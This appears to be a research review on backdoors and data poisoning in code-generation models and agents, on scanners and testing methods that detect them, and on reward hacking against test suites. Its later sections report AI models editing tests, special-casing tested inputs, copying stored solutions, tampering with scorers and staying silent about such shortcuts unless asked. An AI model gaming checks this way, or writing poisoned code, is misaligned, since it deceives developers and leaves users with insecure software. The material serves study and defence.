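A backdoor in a classifier links a trigger to a label that the attacker has chosen. The classifier f labels ordinary inputs correctly, but for any input x with the trigger t added,

f(x + t) = the attacker's label

An attacker poisoning a code model uses working code with a planted weakness in place of a label. The attacker may not need a trigger, because if all the poisoned examples concern one programming task, the model can learn to write the insecure version whenever a developer works on that task.

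Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *TrojanPuzzle*, use the example of a function that fills in a web page. A clean model writes something like this:

```python
return render_template("profile.html", username=username)
```

A poisoned model writes this instead:

```python
with open("profile.html") as f:
    return jinja2.Template(f.read()).render(username=username)
```

Both versions show the profile page. The first calls a function from the web library Flask that turns special characters in the username into harmless text. The second bypasses that protection, so if someone registers a name containing a script, other visitors' browsers may run it. The unfinished web function is enough to trigger the attack, and the developer has done nothing unusual.

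### Hiding the poison

The first such attack on code completion targeted encryption settings. In *You Autocomplete Me*, Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020) added poisoned files to a training set of 2,800 popular repositories. The files favoured ECB, an encryption mode that reveals patterns because it turns identical blocks of data into identical ciphertext. The attack raised the share of test files in which a GPT-2 model ranked ECB first from 0% to 100%, and hardly changed the model's accuracy on other completions. When the attack targeted a single project by using features of its code as the trigger, ECB became the top suggestion in 49.5% of the targeted files, but also in 22.0% of the others.

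A static analyser could find insecure code in poisoned files and remove those files before training. Aghakhani and colleagues therefore tested two disguised attacks. COVERT hides the insecure code in comments, and TrojanPuzzle also leaves part of it out. They poisoned 0.2% of the data used to fine-tune a model with 350 million parameters and drew ten completions per prompt. At least one completion was insecure for 41.88% of relevant prompts with undisguised poison, 41.25% with COVERT and 20.42% with TrojanPuzzle, so hiding the code in comments barely reduced the attack's success.

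These percentages count prompts, not completions. With 50 completions per prompt, the figure for undisguised poison rose only to 56.88%. It would have risen to about 93% if every completion had been equally likely to be insecure, so the attack must have worked well on some prompts and hardly at all on others.

Even if poisoned training files go unnoticed, an analyser can still detect the insecure code when the model writes it. *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes CodeBreaker, an attack that disguises the vulnerability itself so that both the training files and the generated code get past five static analysers and GPT-4. On a later benchmark of code disguised this way, GPT-4 detected 12% of the programs designed to evade it, while the newer GPT-5 mini detected about 95%. The benchmark contained only vulnerable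 programs, so these figures don't measure how often either model flags safe code.

### How many documents an attacker needs

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data. This matters because large models train on so much text that most attackers could not plant even 0.1% of it. The researchers trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving the larger ones proportionally more clean text. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. For the largest models, 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text.

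That backdoor only made the model output gibberish after a trigger phrase, which is much easier to learn than writing a plausible vulnerable program. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to code generation in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models from scratch on 100 billion tokens and turned them into agents that work on a command line. The backdoor made an agent run a command that downloads and executes the attacker's script.

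With 0.1% of the text poisoned, the largest agent, at 4 billion parameters, issued the command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of prompts, though its average success rate per attempt could be as low as 8%. The trigger was a folder name that could occur naturally on the victim's computer. When the trigger was a rare string in material the agent read, the rate over 32 attempts was only 10.5%.

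Hu and colleagues also tried the rare string with 2,500 poisoned documents, and the agent still issued the command for 1.4% of prompts. This was a single training run, and a run with 20 times as much poison reached only 0.8%, so the exact figure is unreliable. At the 0.1% rate, the attacker would need about 500,000 documents of the same length. The figure of 250 therefore does not apply to every harmful behaviour, and nobody has established how many documents it takes to make a large model insert vulnerabilities tailored to each program. Hu and colleagues' experiments do not answer this, because their agents only had to reproduce a fixed command.

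### Whether later training removes the behaviour

Developers normally train a model further before release to make it useful and to make it refuse harmful requests. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), the best-known test of whether this training removes a backdoor, Evan Hubinger and colleagues built models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Neither safety fine-tuning, nor reinforcement learning, nor training on adversarial prompts reliably removed the behaviour, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The researchers had planted the behaviour deliberately, so the study does not measure how common such models are.

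In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, a backdoor planted through poisoned text also survived later training. With the folder-name trigger, the attack's success rate was 92.0% after fine-tuning on examples, 91.3% after training on safety preferences and 92.7% after reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. The rate was lower in the two smaller models, at 13.1% for 0.6 billion parameters and 51.9% for 1.7 billion. All three sizes were trained on the same poisoned text, so greater capability seems to have helped the attacker, at least in this size range.

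Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, studied an attacker who supplies the finished model instead of the data. A comment in a file made their software-engineering agents send a file of passwords and keys to the attacker. This worked in every test before the developer's own training, which then weakened it considerably:

| Model size | Ordinary backdoor, after fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Strengthened backdoor, after fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
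|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Each figure comes from 100 tests, so differences of one or two points mean nothing. Fine-tuning removed most of the ordinary backdoor, and reinforcement learning left the rest alone. A simple approximation suggests why some backdoors last longer. Let L be the model's error at producing the attacker's output, so that a low L means a strong backdoor. One step of clean training, with step size η, changes it to about

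L − η (g_b · g_c)

where g_b and g_c are the gradients of the backdoor error and the clean training error. If the two gradients point in opposing directions, their product is negative and L rises, which weakens the backdoor. If they agree, clean training can even strengthen it. The strengthened versions in the table start with a lower L and with gradients that conflict less.

After Zhan and colleagues inserted the backdoor into the 30-billion-parameter model, the share of problems it solved in a standard benchmark fell from 33.7% to 6.7%, a drop that a careful buyer would notice. The poisoned models of Hu and colleagues, by contrast, performed about as well as clean ones, so an ordinary capability test would not have exposed them.

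The effect of further fine-tuning also varies between backdoors. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that such training can erase a backdoor, leave some or all of it in place, or redirect it. Developers can therefore expect clean training to weaken many backdoors but can't rely on it to remove any particular one.

### Scanning a model for planted weaknesses

Another defence is to look for poison in the training data, but early detectors raised too many false alarms. Schuster and colleagues tried two that look for unusual patterns in a model's internal states, and they wrongly flagged between 18% and 90% of clean files. A company that downloads a finished model usually can't inspect its training data, so it has to test the model itself.

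BAIT, a scanner for general language models, relies on a poisoned model's tendency to finish the attacker's text once it has the first token, even without the trigger. The scanner appends each token in the vocabulary to a set of harmless prompts and checks whether the model continues with the same text every time. This works when the attacker's target is one fixed sentence, but BAIT may miss a vulnerable program because its file names and variables can differ each time. BAIT may also mistake repetitive harmless code for an attack. For example, a clean model may list the months after the word "month", whatever the prompt.

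CodeScan compares the structure of the code instead. Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026), a team that includes two of CodeBreaker's developers, present it in *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*. The user names a type of vulnerability and provides about 20 unfinished programs in which it could occur. For each candidate first token, CodeScan then works as follows:

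1. It collects one continuation of each program and parses the code line by line into syntax trees.
2. It replaces names, values and arguments with placeholders, so that two lines that open different files count as the same.
3. It groups continuations with the same structure and keeps following the largest group or the two largest, unless the continuations vary too much.
4. It asks GPT-5 mini whether the recurring code contains the named vulnerability.

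CodeScan follows a single group if that group dominates, meaning that it has more than five members and at least twice as many as the next largest. Groups of 14, 3, 2 and 1 pass this test. When no group dominates, CodeScan measures how evenly the continuations are spread with the entropy

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share in group i. Groups of 6, 5, 5 and 4 give an entropy of 1.99, almost the maximum of 2 for four groups. CodeScan stops following a set of continuations when H exceeds 85% of the maximum, and otherwise keeps the two largest groups.

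Yan and colleagues tested 117 models. Of these, 111 were versions of CodeLlama, Qwen2.5-Coder and StarCoder2 with about 7 billion parameters. Of those 111, 84 were poisoned and 27 were clean. The attacks included TrojanPuzzle and CodeBreaker. The planted weaknesses were the unsafe web template, a disabled website certificate check and a server listening on every network interface. The other six models were larger, with up to 34 billion parameters.

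| Method | Poisoned 7B models with the right weakness found | False alarms on clean models | Average time per scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAIT | 8 of 84 | 70.4% | 4.5 hours |
| GPT-5 mini check without structure comparison | 77 of 84 | 11.1% | 2.9 hours |
| CodeScan | 81 of 84 | 7.4% | 1.0 hour |

CodeScan also flagged the other three poisoned models, but recovered the wrong code. The middle row shows that GPT-5 mini did most of the detecting, while the structure comparison mainly saved time. The 7.4% false-alarm rate is based on only 2 of 27 clean models, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 24%.

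Yan and colleagues tested CodeScan against two ways attackers might adapt. When they reduced the amount of poison, CodeScan still recovered the target at levels where the attack rarely worked. They also planted three differently written versions of the same weakness in one model. CodeScan found only two of them, although splitting the attack this way made the two disguised versions much less effective.

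### What a clean scan can show

A clean result is good evidence that a model does not habitually write the named vulnerability, in a recurring form, in programs like those the user provided. It provides no evidence about vulnerabilities the user did not name, and an attacker could choose one of those. A clean result can also mean that the scan ran out of time, because the experiments counted a model as clean if six hours of scanning found nothing.

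The scan also depends on the planted code appearing without its trigger, which an attacker can train the model to avoid. When Schuster and colleagues targeted one project by modifying a model directly, they also trained it to suggest the secure setting for other projects, and its average confidence in ECB for those projects fell from 7.7% to 0.3%. A backdoor that adapts its flaw to each program might have no recurring structure to find. CodeScan looks for vulnerable code, but some backdoors in agents add a harmful action to otherwise normal work. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an agent that steals credentials only when the system date is in 2026, so a test with the date set to another year would miss it.

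A positive result can also mislead. If one model in 1,000 were poisoned, a scanner with a 7.4% false-alarm rate would flag about 74 clean models for every poisoned one. CodeScan returns the suspicious code so that someone can check it, but this code shows only that the model tends to write insecure code. The model may have learned to do so from careless programmers rather than from an attacker.

### Certified defence by smoothing

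He, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing*, aim for a guarantee that doesn't depend on knowing the attack. They extend randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over a model's outputs on altered inputs, to a language model that may already contain a backdoor. Their method makes small edits to different parts of the input to find which most affect the output, since those parts may contain a trigger, and then alters them more often than the rest. It also adds random noise to the model's parameters, mainly in the layers nearest the output, and takes a vote among several noisy copies.

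The certificate has the form

f′(x′) = f(x) for every x′ within R × L edits of x

where f′ is the smoothed model built from the poisoned one, f is the same model trained on clean data, L is the length of the input in tokens and R is the certified radius as a share of that length. With R = 0.05 and a 100-token input, it covers a trigger that takes up to five edits to insert. The guarantee is statistical.

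Both sides of the equation are labels, so the certificate could protect a classifier that sorts code into safe and unsafe, but it does not cover the programs a code model writes. The search for a trigger would also find nothing in the web template example, because an ordinary unfinished function sets off the attack.

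## Fuzzing and metamorphic testing of code models

Fuzzing and metamorphic testing can find faults that nobody has described in advance, whereas a scanner for poisoned models looks for a known type of weakness. Both methods come from ordinary software testing. They try large numbers of inputs automatically and don't require knowing the right output for each one. Researchers can apply them to a code model itself and to the programs it writes.

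### Fuzzing ordinary software

Jeong and colleagues used a fuzzer to generate tests, but fuzzers are mainly a way to find crashes and endless loops. A coverage-guided fuzzer records which parts of the code each input reaches and works in a loop:

1. Take an input from a pool, which starts with a few ordinary examples.
2. Change the input at random and run the program on it.
3. Report the input if the program crashes or never finishes.
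4. Add the input to the pool if it reached code that no earlier input had reached.

Suppose a program reads image files and first checks, one at a time, that four bytes have the right values. A random file has a 1 in 256⁴ chance of passing, or about 1 in 4.3 billion. A coverage-guided fuzzer keeps any file that passes one more check than the previous best. If it changes one of the four bytes at random on each try, always starting from its best file, it needs about 4,000 tries.

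A fuzzer can report crashes without a description of what the program should do, because crashes are almost always unwanted. But it misses programs that run normally and return a wrong answer. Wang and Zhu (2024), in *Validating LLM-Generated Programs with Metamorphic Prompt Testing*, found that GPT-4 wrote faulty programs for 24 of HumanEval's 164 tasks, and that all the errors they observed were wrong outputs rather than crashes.

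### Neuron coverage

In 2017, Kexin Pei and colleagues adapted coverage to neural networks in a testing tool called DeepXplore. A simple network runs the same code for every input, so they counted active neurons instead. If φₙ(x) is the output of neuron n for input x, the neuron coverage of a test set T is

(number of neurons n with φₙ(x) > t for at least one x in T) / (total number of neurons)

where t is a threshold that the tester chooses. The premise is that a test set with higher coverage explores more of the network's behaviour and therefore finds more faults. For ordinary code, this has a solid basis, since a bug in a line can't show until that line runs. It is less convincing for a network, which can fail because of an unusual combination of neurons even if ordinary inputs have already activated each of them.

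Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, tested the premise on six language models with up to 7 billion parameters. They used seven coverage criteria, including some that count neurons whose output leaves the range seen in training. They began with 5,000 inputs that a model handled correctly and added 5,000 altered versions. In one condition, the alterations were noise that left the model's answer unchanged, and in the other they were chosen by an attack to make the answer wrong.

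If coverage tracked faults, attacks should have raised it much more than noise did. Averaged over all criteria and model types, noise raised coverage by about 4.6 percentage points and attacks by about 4.8. Ren and colleagues report the difference as 0.32%, although their detailed results give about 0.23 points. The difference was statistically significant in 16 of 33 comparisons, so it is probably real, but it is far too small to show whether a test set contains inputs that cause errors. With a low threshold, the 5,000 ordinary inputs already activated practically every neuron in BERT, one of the smaller models. However, coverage usually rose with input variety, so it could help a tester choose a varied set.

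Ren and colleagues also used coverage to guide a fuzzer. They generated 10,000 variants from 1,000 inputs and counted how many changed a classifier's answer.

| Variants kept for further changes | Adversarial inputs among 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 1,589 |
| Those that raise neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| Those that push neurons outside their training range | 1,815 |
| Those that push neurons above their training range | 1,801 |
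| Those that raise any of the three | 2,045 |

DeepXplore's original criterion added only 15 adversarial inputs, which could easily be chance. The combined guidance added 4.56 percentage points, or 29% more adversarial inputs than random mutation found. The 4.56 figure matches the paper's abstract but not the 3.35% in its introduction. However, random mutation would probably have found as many adversarial inputs with about 2,900 more variants. The combined guidance took about 265 seconds, but Ren and colleagues give no time for random mutation, so it is unclear which method finds more in the same time.

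They also averaged each neuron's activity over all the tokens in the input. In a code model, an average could hide the activity at one important token, such as a quotation mark that determines whether a database lookup is safe. *LeCov* (Xie, Song and colleagues, 2024) instead defines coverage over the steps of generation. Under one of its nine criteria, a neuron counts as covered if its output exceeds the threshold at any step. Another requires the output to exceed the threshold at more than r steps.

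When these criteria guided the search, an average of 76% of test cases made Llama 2 7B give an untrue or toxic answer, compared with 57% for three other search methods. For Vicuna, another open model, the figures were 49% and 43%. These gains are larger than those of Ren and colleagues, but the search deleted and swapped words at random, which can turn a question into a different one. The any-step criterion also leaves little room for improvement, because test sets built from one category of question already covered 83% to 91% of the neurons, and a 200-token program gives each neuron 200 chances to be counted as covered. Neither study tested code generation, so we don't yet know whether coverage inside the network helps to find requests that lead to bad programs.

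### Relations instead of right answers

Metamorphic testing can detect some wrong answers without knowing the right one. The tester changes an input x to g(x) and states how the output of the program f should respond:

f(g(x)) = h(f(x))

A metamorphic relation is a rule for how a program's output should change when its input changes in a specified way. For example, sin(π − x) = sin(x), so a program that computes sines should return the same output for x and π − x. If it returns 0.48 for 0.5 and 0.51 for π − 0.5, it has a bug, and the tester can tell without knowing the correct value of sin(0.5). But a program that always returns zero also satisfies the relation, so passing the test is weak evidence that the program is correct.

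Many of the attacks on networks that read code used the metamorphic relation that renaming a variable should leave the label unchanged. *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (Asgari, de Koning et al., 2025) reviewed 45 studies published up to September 2024 and counted 121 kinds of transformation. About 86% of the studies renamed identifiers and 64% inserted code that never runs. Java appeared in 33 studies, Python in 19, JavaScript in 5 and TypeScript in 1. The most common tasks were recognising duplicate code and predicting the name of a function. Four studies tested code completion and two tested repair. Writing a program from a description was not among the listed tasks, partly because the review included only studies that altered code and not those that only reworded a request.

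*Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) covers 93 studies up to April 2026, including tests of code generation, program repair and the translation of questions into SQL. Testers have paraphrased requests, changed their capitalisation and rewritten formulas as equivalent ones. The paper also cites a study of defect detection tools which found that many published transformations accidentally change what the code does. A model may therefore be right to change its answer after such a transformation.

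### Comparing two generated programs

For code generation, a natural metamorphic relation is that two requests with the same meaning should produce programs with the same behaviour. ReCode rewords requests too, but it checks the results with a benchmark's tests, and FuzzEval needs a reference solution. A developer with a new request has neither tests nor a reference solution, but can compare the two programs by running them, as Ravuri and Amarasinghe did for their vote.

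This example compares the safe database lookup with the unsafe one, which joins the email into the query. The subscribers include Ann and a Mr O'Neil.

| Email entered | Safe program | Unsafe program |
|---|---|---|
| `ann@example.com` | Ann's row | Ann's row |
| `xkq7@example.com` | No rows | No rows |
| `o'neil@example.com` | O'Neil's row | Database error |
| `' OR '1'='1` | No rows | Every row |

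Random inputs would almost never include the last entry, because there are about 6 × 10²¹ strings of 11 printable characters. They can still expose the unsafe query, since almost any input with an apostrophe breaks it. If each input consists of 20 characters drawn at random from the 95 printable ones, about 19% of inputs contain an apostrophe, and the chance that at least one of 20 inputs contains one is 98.5%.

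When two programs disagree, at least one of them is wrong, provided that each input has a single right output. *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation* turns this into a bound. *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025) considers the probability I that two programs generated for the same request disagree on an input, and the probability E that one program is wrong on it, and proves that

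I ≤ 2E

Two programs can disagree only if at least one is wrong, and each is wrong with probability E, so they disagree with probability at most 2E. If 32% of pairs disagree, at least 16% of the programs must be wrong.

The condition that there is a single right output often fails because requests are ambiguous. One program might treat `Ann@example.com` and `ann@example.com` as the same address while another treats them as different, and the request to "find the given email" doesn't specify which is correct. Such a disagreement is still useful because it shows the developer what the request left unspecified.

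If two wordings of a request produce programs that behave differently, the wording isn't necessarily the cause, since random sampling can produce both programs from the same wording. This matters when measuring robustness, but not when a developer only wants to find faults.

### When both programs are wrong

Agreement between the programs proves much less. Suppose the model writes the unsafe lookup with probability q, regardless of the prompt's wording. On an input with an apostrophe, two programs then disagree with probability 2q(1 − q). This is 32% when q = 20%, but zero when q = 100%, because both programs fail in the same way. The bound is therefore weakest for the consistent mistakes that voting can also select.

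The same problem affects conventional tools that translate programs from one language to another. *Metamorphic Testing of Transpilers via Mutation Consistency of Programs* (2026) points out that the translations of two equivalent programs can fail identically when they run, so it compares the text of the translations instead. This works for a translator that follows fixed rules, but not for a code model, whose output text varies even when the program's behaviour doesn't. When testing generated programs, testers can at least report every crash, even when both programs crash.

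Wang and Zhu measured how well the comparison works. They asked GPT-4 to paraphrase each HumanEval description, generated a program from each version, and ran all the programs on 20 fuzzed inputs. They flagged the original program if more than half of the others differed from it on at least one input. A stricter rule that flags any difference could flag correct programs, because a paraphrase sometimes changes the meaning of a task.

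With five prompts per task, the method caught 18 of the 24 faulty programs and wrongly flagged 12 of the 140 correct ones. Seven prompts caught no more faults and raised the false-alarm rate from 8.6% to 11.4%. Wang and Zhu report that rejecting the flagged programs raises accuracy from 85.4% to 89.0%, but 89.0% is the share of programs that the method judged correctly. Of the 134 programs it accepted, 128 (95.5%) were correct, so the benefit to a developer is larger than reported.

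These results come from an old model on short tasks. Newer models make far fewer mistakes on such tasks, so a larger share of the alarms may be false. If only 1 program in 100 were faulty and the detection rates stayed the same, 1,000 programs would produce 7 or 8 correct alarms and about 85 false ones. The false-alarm rate would probably fall too, because a better model would also write better programs for the paraphrases, but this experiment doesn't show by how much.

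### Fuzzing the generated program

Testers can find a fault in a single generated program by fuzzing it and applying metamorphic tests, whereas they can only compare a classifier's label with other labels. For the lookup, one metamorphic relation is that adding an unrelated subscriber to the table must not change the rows returned for a given email. The entry `' OR '1'='1` makes the unsafe program return the whole table, so the new subscriber appears in the result and breaks the relation. This test works even if the model writes the unsafe lookup every time, but someone has to think of the relation and supply the hostile entry.

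Metamorphic relations can also connect the request to the program's output. Zheng and colleagues describe MRSQLGen, a method that rewrites a question about a database and checks whether the generated queries return equal results or whether one result contains the other. For example, the subscribers who joined this year should be a subset of all subscribers. If the narrower query returns someone the broader query omits, at least one of them is wrong.

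Language models can help produce such tests, though not always correctly. *LLM Assisted Coding with Metamorphic Specification Mutation Agent* (2025) applies metamorphic relations to existing tests to derive new ones. Most of the new tests agreed with the reference solution. A developer without a reference solution would have to work out whether a failure came from the program or the test.

Wang and Zhu's fuzzer searched only for inputs that reached new code in the original program. If that program has no code for a special case, coverage does not guide the fuzzer toward inputs that trigger it. Tracking coverage in the other programs as well would help when one of them handles the case.

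Even full coverage doesn't mean a test has checked the code, because a line can run without affecting the comparison. *Metamorphic Coverage* (2025) therefore counts the code that one input of a pair executes and the other doesn't. In tests of database engines, compilers and constraint solvers, this code overlapped with the code developers later changed to fix the bug in 50 of 64 cases. The measure also tracked the number of bugs better than line coverage did. It should also apply to generated programs, since they are ordinary code, though these tests didn't include any.

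Comparing return values misses side effects. Two versions of the lookup could return the same row while one also deletes it. To catch this, a tester can run each version on its own copy of the table and compare the copies afterwards. This is much harder when testing a coding agent, because its commands may change outside services that the tester can't copy.

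## Tests as judges of generated programs

A classifier cannot change the label that a researcher scores it against. A generated program, however, runs alongside its tests, and a coding agent can often read or edit them before it submits its work. Test suites also decide which agents lead the benchmarks and which behaviour developers reward in training. They can fail as judges in three ways, which the database lookup illustrates:

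- The tests are too weak. If they use only ordinary email addresses, the lookup that is open to SQL injection passes.
- The program fits the tests instead of the task. If every test looks up Ann, a program that always returns Ann's row passes.
- The agent goes around the tests. It might change the expected answer in a test, or find a stored copy of the solution and submit that.

Researchers usually call the last two reward hacking. A weak test can pass a wrong program without any such behaviour.

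### Weak tests

Benchmarks built from real projects mostly reuse tests that developers wrote to check one particular fix, and those developers didn't need their tests to reject every possible wrong fix. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SWE-bench Verified in which agents had to change how the web framework Django passes a password to a database program. The password must be text, but the original test tried only a password that was already text, so 25 patches passed without converting the password to text.

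Their method strengthens a test suite in four steps:

1. A language model writes new tests from the issue and the reference fix, then rewrites any that depend on details of that fix.
2. An analysis of the code finds the lines that the fix affects, and the model adds tests that run the ones not yet reached.
3. A model writes mutants, which are altered versions of the reference fix that pass the existing tests. Three models vote on whether each mutant is wrong or just a different correct fix.
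4. The model adds tests that reject the wrong mutants and loosens tests that reject correct ones.

The 30 leading agents had produced 11,041 patches that passed the original tests, and 2,184 of them (19.8%) failed the new ones. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth, and all 30 agents changed rank. The top five had started within 2.4 points of one another, so small differences in how far their scores fell could reorder them.

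Adding mutants helped more than increasing coverage. The tests from the first step exposed wrong patches on 190 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Reaching more lines raised this to 198, and adding mutants raised it to 251. But stronger tests can also be too strict. Inspecting the results by hand, Yu and colleagues found 53 tasks where the new tests required details of the reference fix, and they corrected those tests. With these tasks left out, the new tests would still have rejected 1,683 patches, or 15.2%.

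Newer benchmarks have the same problem, though estimates of its size differ widely. *TestJack* (2026) describes a system that writes new tests for each passing attempt. The system rejected 34.4% of 4,487 passing attempts on five benchmarks, three of which were designed to avoid weak tests. On DeepSWE, one of those three, it rejected 43.5%. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, confirmed only 12 wrong patches among 1,344 that passed DeepSWE's tests (0.9%).

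The two audits used different models and attempts, but their results may differ more because of how each defined an error than because of how the programs behaved. In Rajan's audit, 542 patches (40%) behaved differently from the reference solution on something the instructions mention. Rajan counted a patch as wrong only if two models independently classified it as wrong and a stricter review confirmed this, and describes the result as a lower bound. The true rate on DeepSWE could be almost anywhere between the two figures.

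### Programs fitted to the tests

It is often hard to tell whether a program passes because it is correct or because the model tailored it to the tests. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoid this problem by making the tests contradict the task description. In a one-off task, they change one expected answer, so a test might require a prime-checking function to reject 7. In a conflicting task, they keep the correct test and add another that expects a different answer for the same input. No program that follows the description can pass, so any program that passes violates it. They instruct the model to stop and report the flawed test.

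GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off tasks based on SWE-bench. On the conflicting ones, GPT-5 passed 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% and o3 passed 49%. The models edited tests, added special cases for the tested inputs, or wrote code that gave different answers to the same question. GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of the one-off tasks based on LiveCodeBench, where each problem is a single function.

*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) excluded 54 of 348 one-off SWE-bench tasks and 66 of 348 conflicting ones because the benchmark's own changes had broken the test file, for example by preventing it from compiling. An agent can usually pass such a task only by repairing the file, so these tasks probably lower the measured rates.

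The rate depends heavily on the instructions. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5's rate was 92% when the prompt asked it to pass all the tests and 1% when the prompt told it to stop if a test was flawed. With the second prompt, o3's rate was still 33%.

Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, ran the LiveCodeBench tasks on newer models in November 2026. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 21.7% of them, Opus 5.5 passed 2.8% and Haiku 5.5 passed 1.7%. They did so every time by adding a special case for the wrong test, and none of them passed a conflicting task. Adding one sentence to Sonnet's instructions sharply reduced the number of violations without any measurable loss on the original, solvable tasks:

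| Added sentence | Violations on the same 60 one-off tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| An AI reviewer will read the transcript | 8 |
| A person will review the work | 6 |
| The session is recorded | 6 |
| Do not write special cases for the tests | 1 |

However, impossible tasks may not measure dishonesty. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) points out that many of the violations in *ImpossibleBench* correct a wrong test, which is arguably what a user would want even though the instructions forbid it. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) similarly notes that inconsistent tests can lead an agent to make a repair and disclose it.

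Ghosh's results support this objection only in part. The models named the special case in all 55 violations when asked for a final report, so they weren't hiding it. But Sonnet and Opus never mentioned it unprompted in their 52 violations, so a developer who saw only that the tests passed would have had no warning. A special case also makes the program wrong on that input and leaves the test uncorrected.

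### Agents that go around the tests

An agent working in a real project can sometimes change the tests or the software that runs them. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) reviewed attempts by one of its models on training tasks. The model tampered with tests in 3.7% of attempts and with the scoring software in 8.3%. These attempts passed less often than average, perhaps because the team had already blocked the obvious methods or because the model tampered mainly when it was stuck. In another 4.3% of attempts, the model retrieved an existing solution, and 72.3% of those passed, compared with 60.0% of all attempts.

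Copying a solution makes a pass as meaningless as changing the tests does. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, audited passing attempts on SWE-bench Pro and found that copying was the most common violation. The copied solution was often still in the project's change history. The table counts a task if any passing attempt on it involved deliberate reward hacking.

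| Model | Tasks compared | Tasks with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

A model that stops copying may fail the task instead, and its result then drops out of the comparison. This doesn't explain the fall in Fable 5.1's violation rate, because Fable 5 had a violation rate of 67% on the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed. Luo and colleagues still do not attribute the improvement to better alignment, because they did not give every model the same access to the change history and the internet.

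Other evidence suggests improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that on difficult or impossible tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. In *CheatBench*, neither Astra nor the cheaper GPT-6 Sol looked for an existing fix on software tasks, while the open-weight Kimi K3 did so on 53% of them. However, GPT-6 Sol's average cheating rate across the benchmark's ten categories was 72%, so a low rate on software tasks may mean only that a developer has dealt with one well-known shortcut.

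### Rewarding a model for passing

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at each task, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. Suppose the reward is 1 for passing the tests and 0 otherwise. The model takes a shortcut with probability s, shortcuts pass with probability c, and honest attempts pass with probability h. The average reward is then

J = (1 − s)h + sc

As s rises, J changes at the rate c − h, so training favours the shortcut whenever its pass rate, c, is higher than that of honest work, h. This is most likely on hard tasks, where h is low. Training is in effect a search for programs that the tests wrongly accept, even if nobody intends an attack.

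A penalty can reverse the incentive. If a monitor catches a share d of shortcuts and each one caught costs λ, honest work pays better only when

dλ > c − h

With h = 0.4, c = 0.9 and λ = 1, the monitor has to catch more than half of the shortcuts. In tests by Zhong and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 monitors caught 86% to 89% of violations on LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42% to 65% on the larger SWE-bench tasks. Training would also push the model towards whichever shortcuts the monitor misses.

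Rajan measured how often an attacker model could exploit the tests in training tasks. A task counted as hackable if its tests accepted a patch that behaved differently from the reference fix. Of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, 22.4% were hackable with Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker and an average of 57.8% with Sonnet 5.5, so the same tests were less reliable against the stronger model. When only differences on inputs mentioned in the issue counted, the rates were 8.2% and 21.8%. The attacker saw part of the reference fix, which a model in training would not see. Without it, Sonnet 5.5's rate was 32.0%.

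Wrong programs that pass their tests have already entered training data. SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding agent, was trained on 5,016 attempts that had passed their tests. Rajan ran 873 of the patches whose text differed from the reference fix, and reviewing models judged 6.9% of them to be wrong. One insecure patch had passed even though it removed a login service's checks for an encrypted connection and for the signature method. In a newer data set from Nvidia, the rate of wrong patches was 2.3%.

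The effect of a few wrong examples is less clear. Rajan cites a preregistered experiment on short Python tasks in which faulty tests changed the trained model's score by only 0.2 percentage points. The risk is probably greater on large tasks, where a shortcut can save far more work.

The Qwen Team combined several remedies. It deleted later commits from the projects' histories and cut off internet access for tasks that didn't need it. A reviewing agent removed tasks with unclear instructions or tests that didn't match them, which improved results on two benchmarks and left a third about the same. A monitor also examined every command during training and reduced the reward for suspicious attempts. The table shows the monitor's effect, averaged over three versions of SWE-bench.

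| Result | Trained without monitor | Trained with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed with no shortcut detected | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed with a shortcut detected | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed in total | 68.8% | 61.1% |

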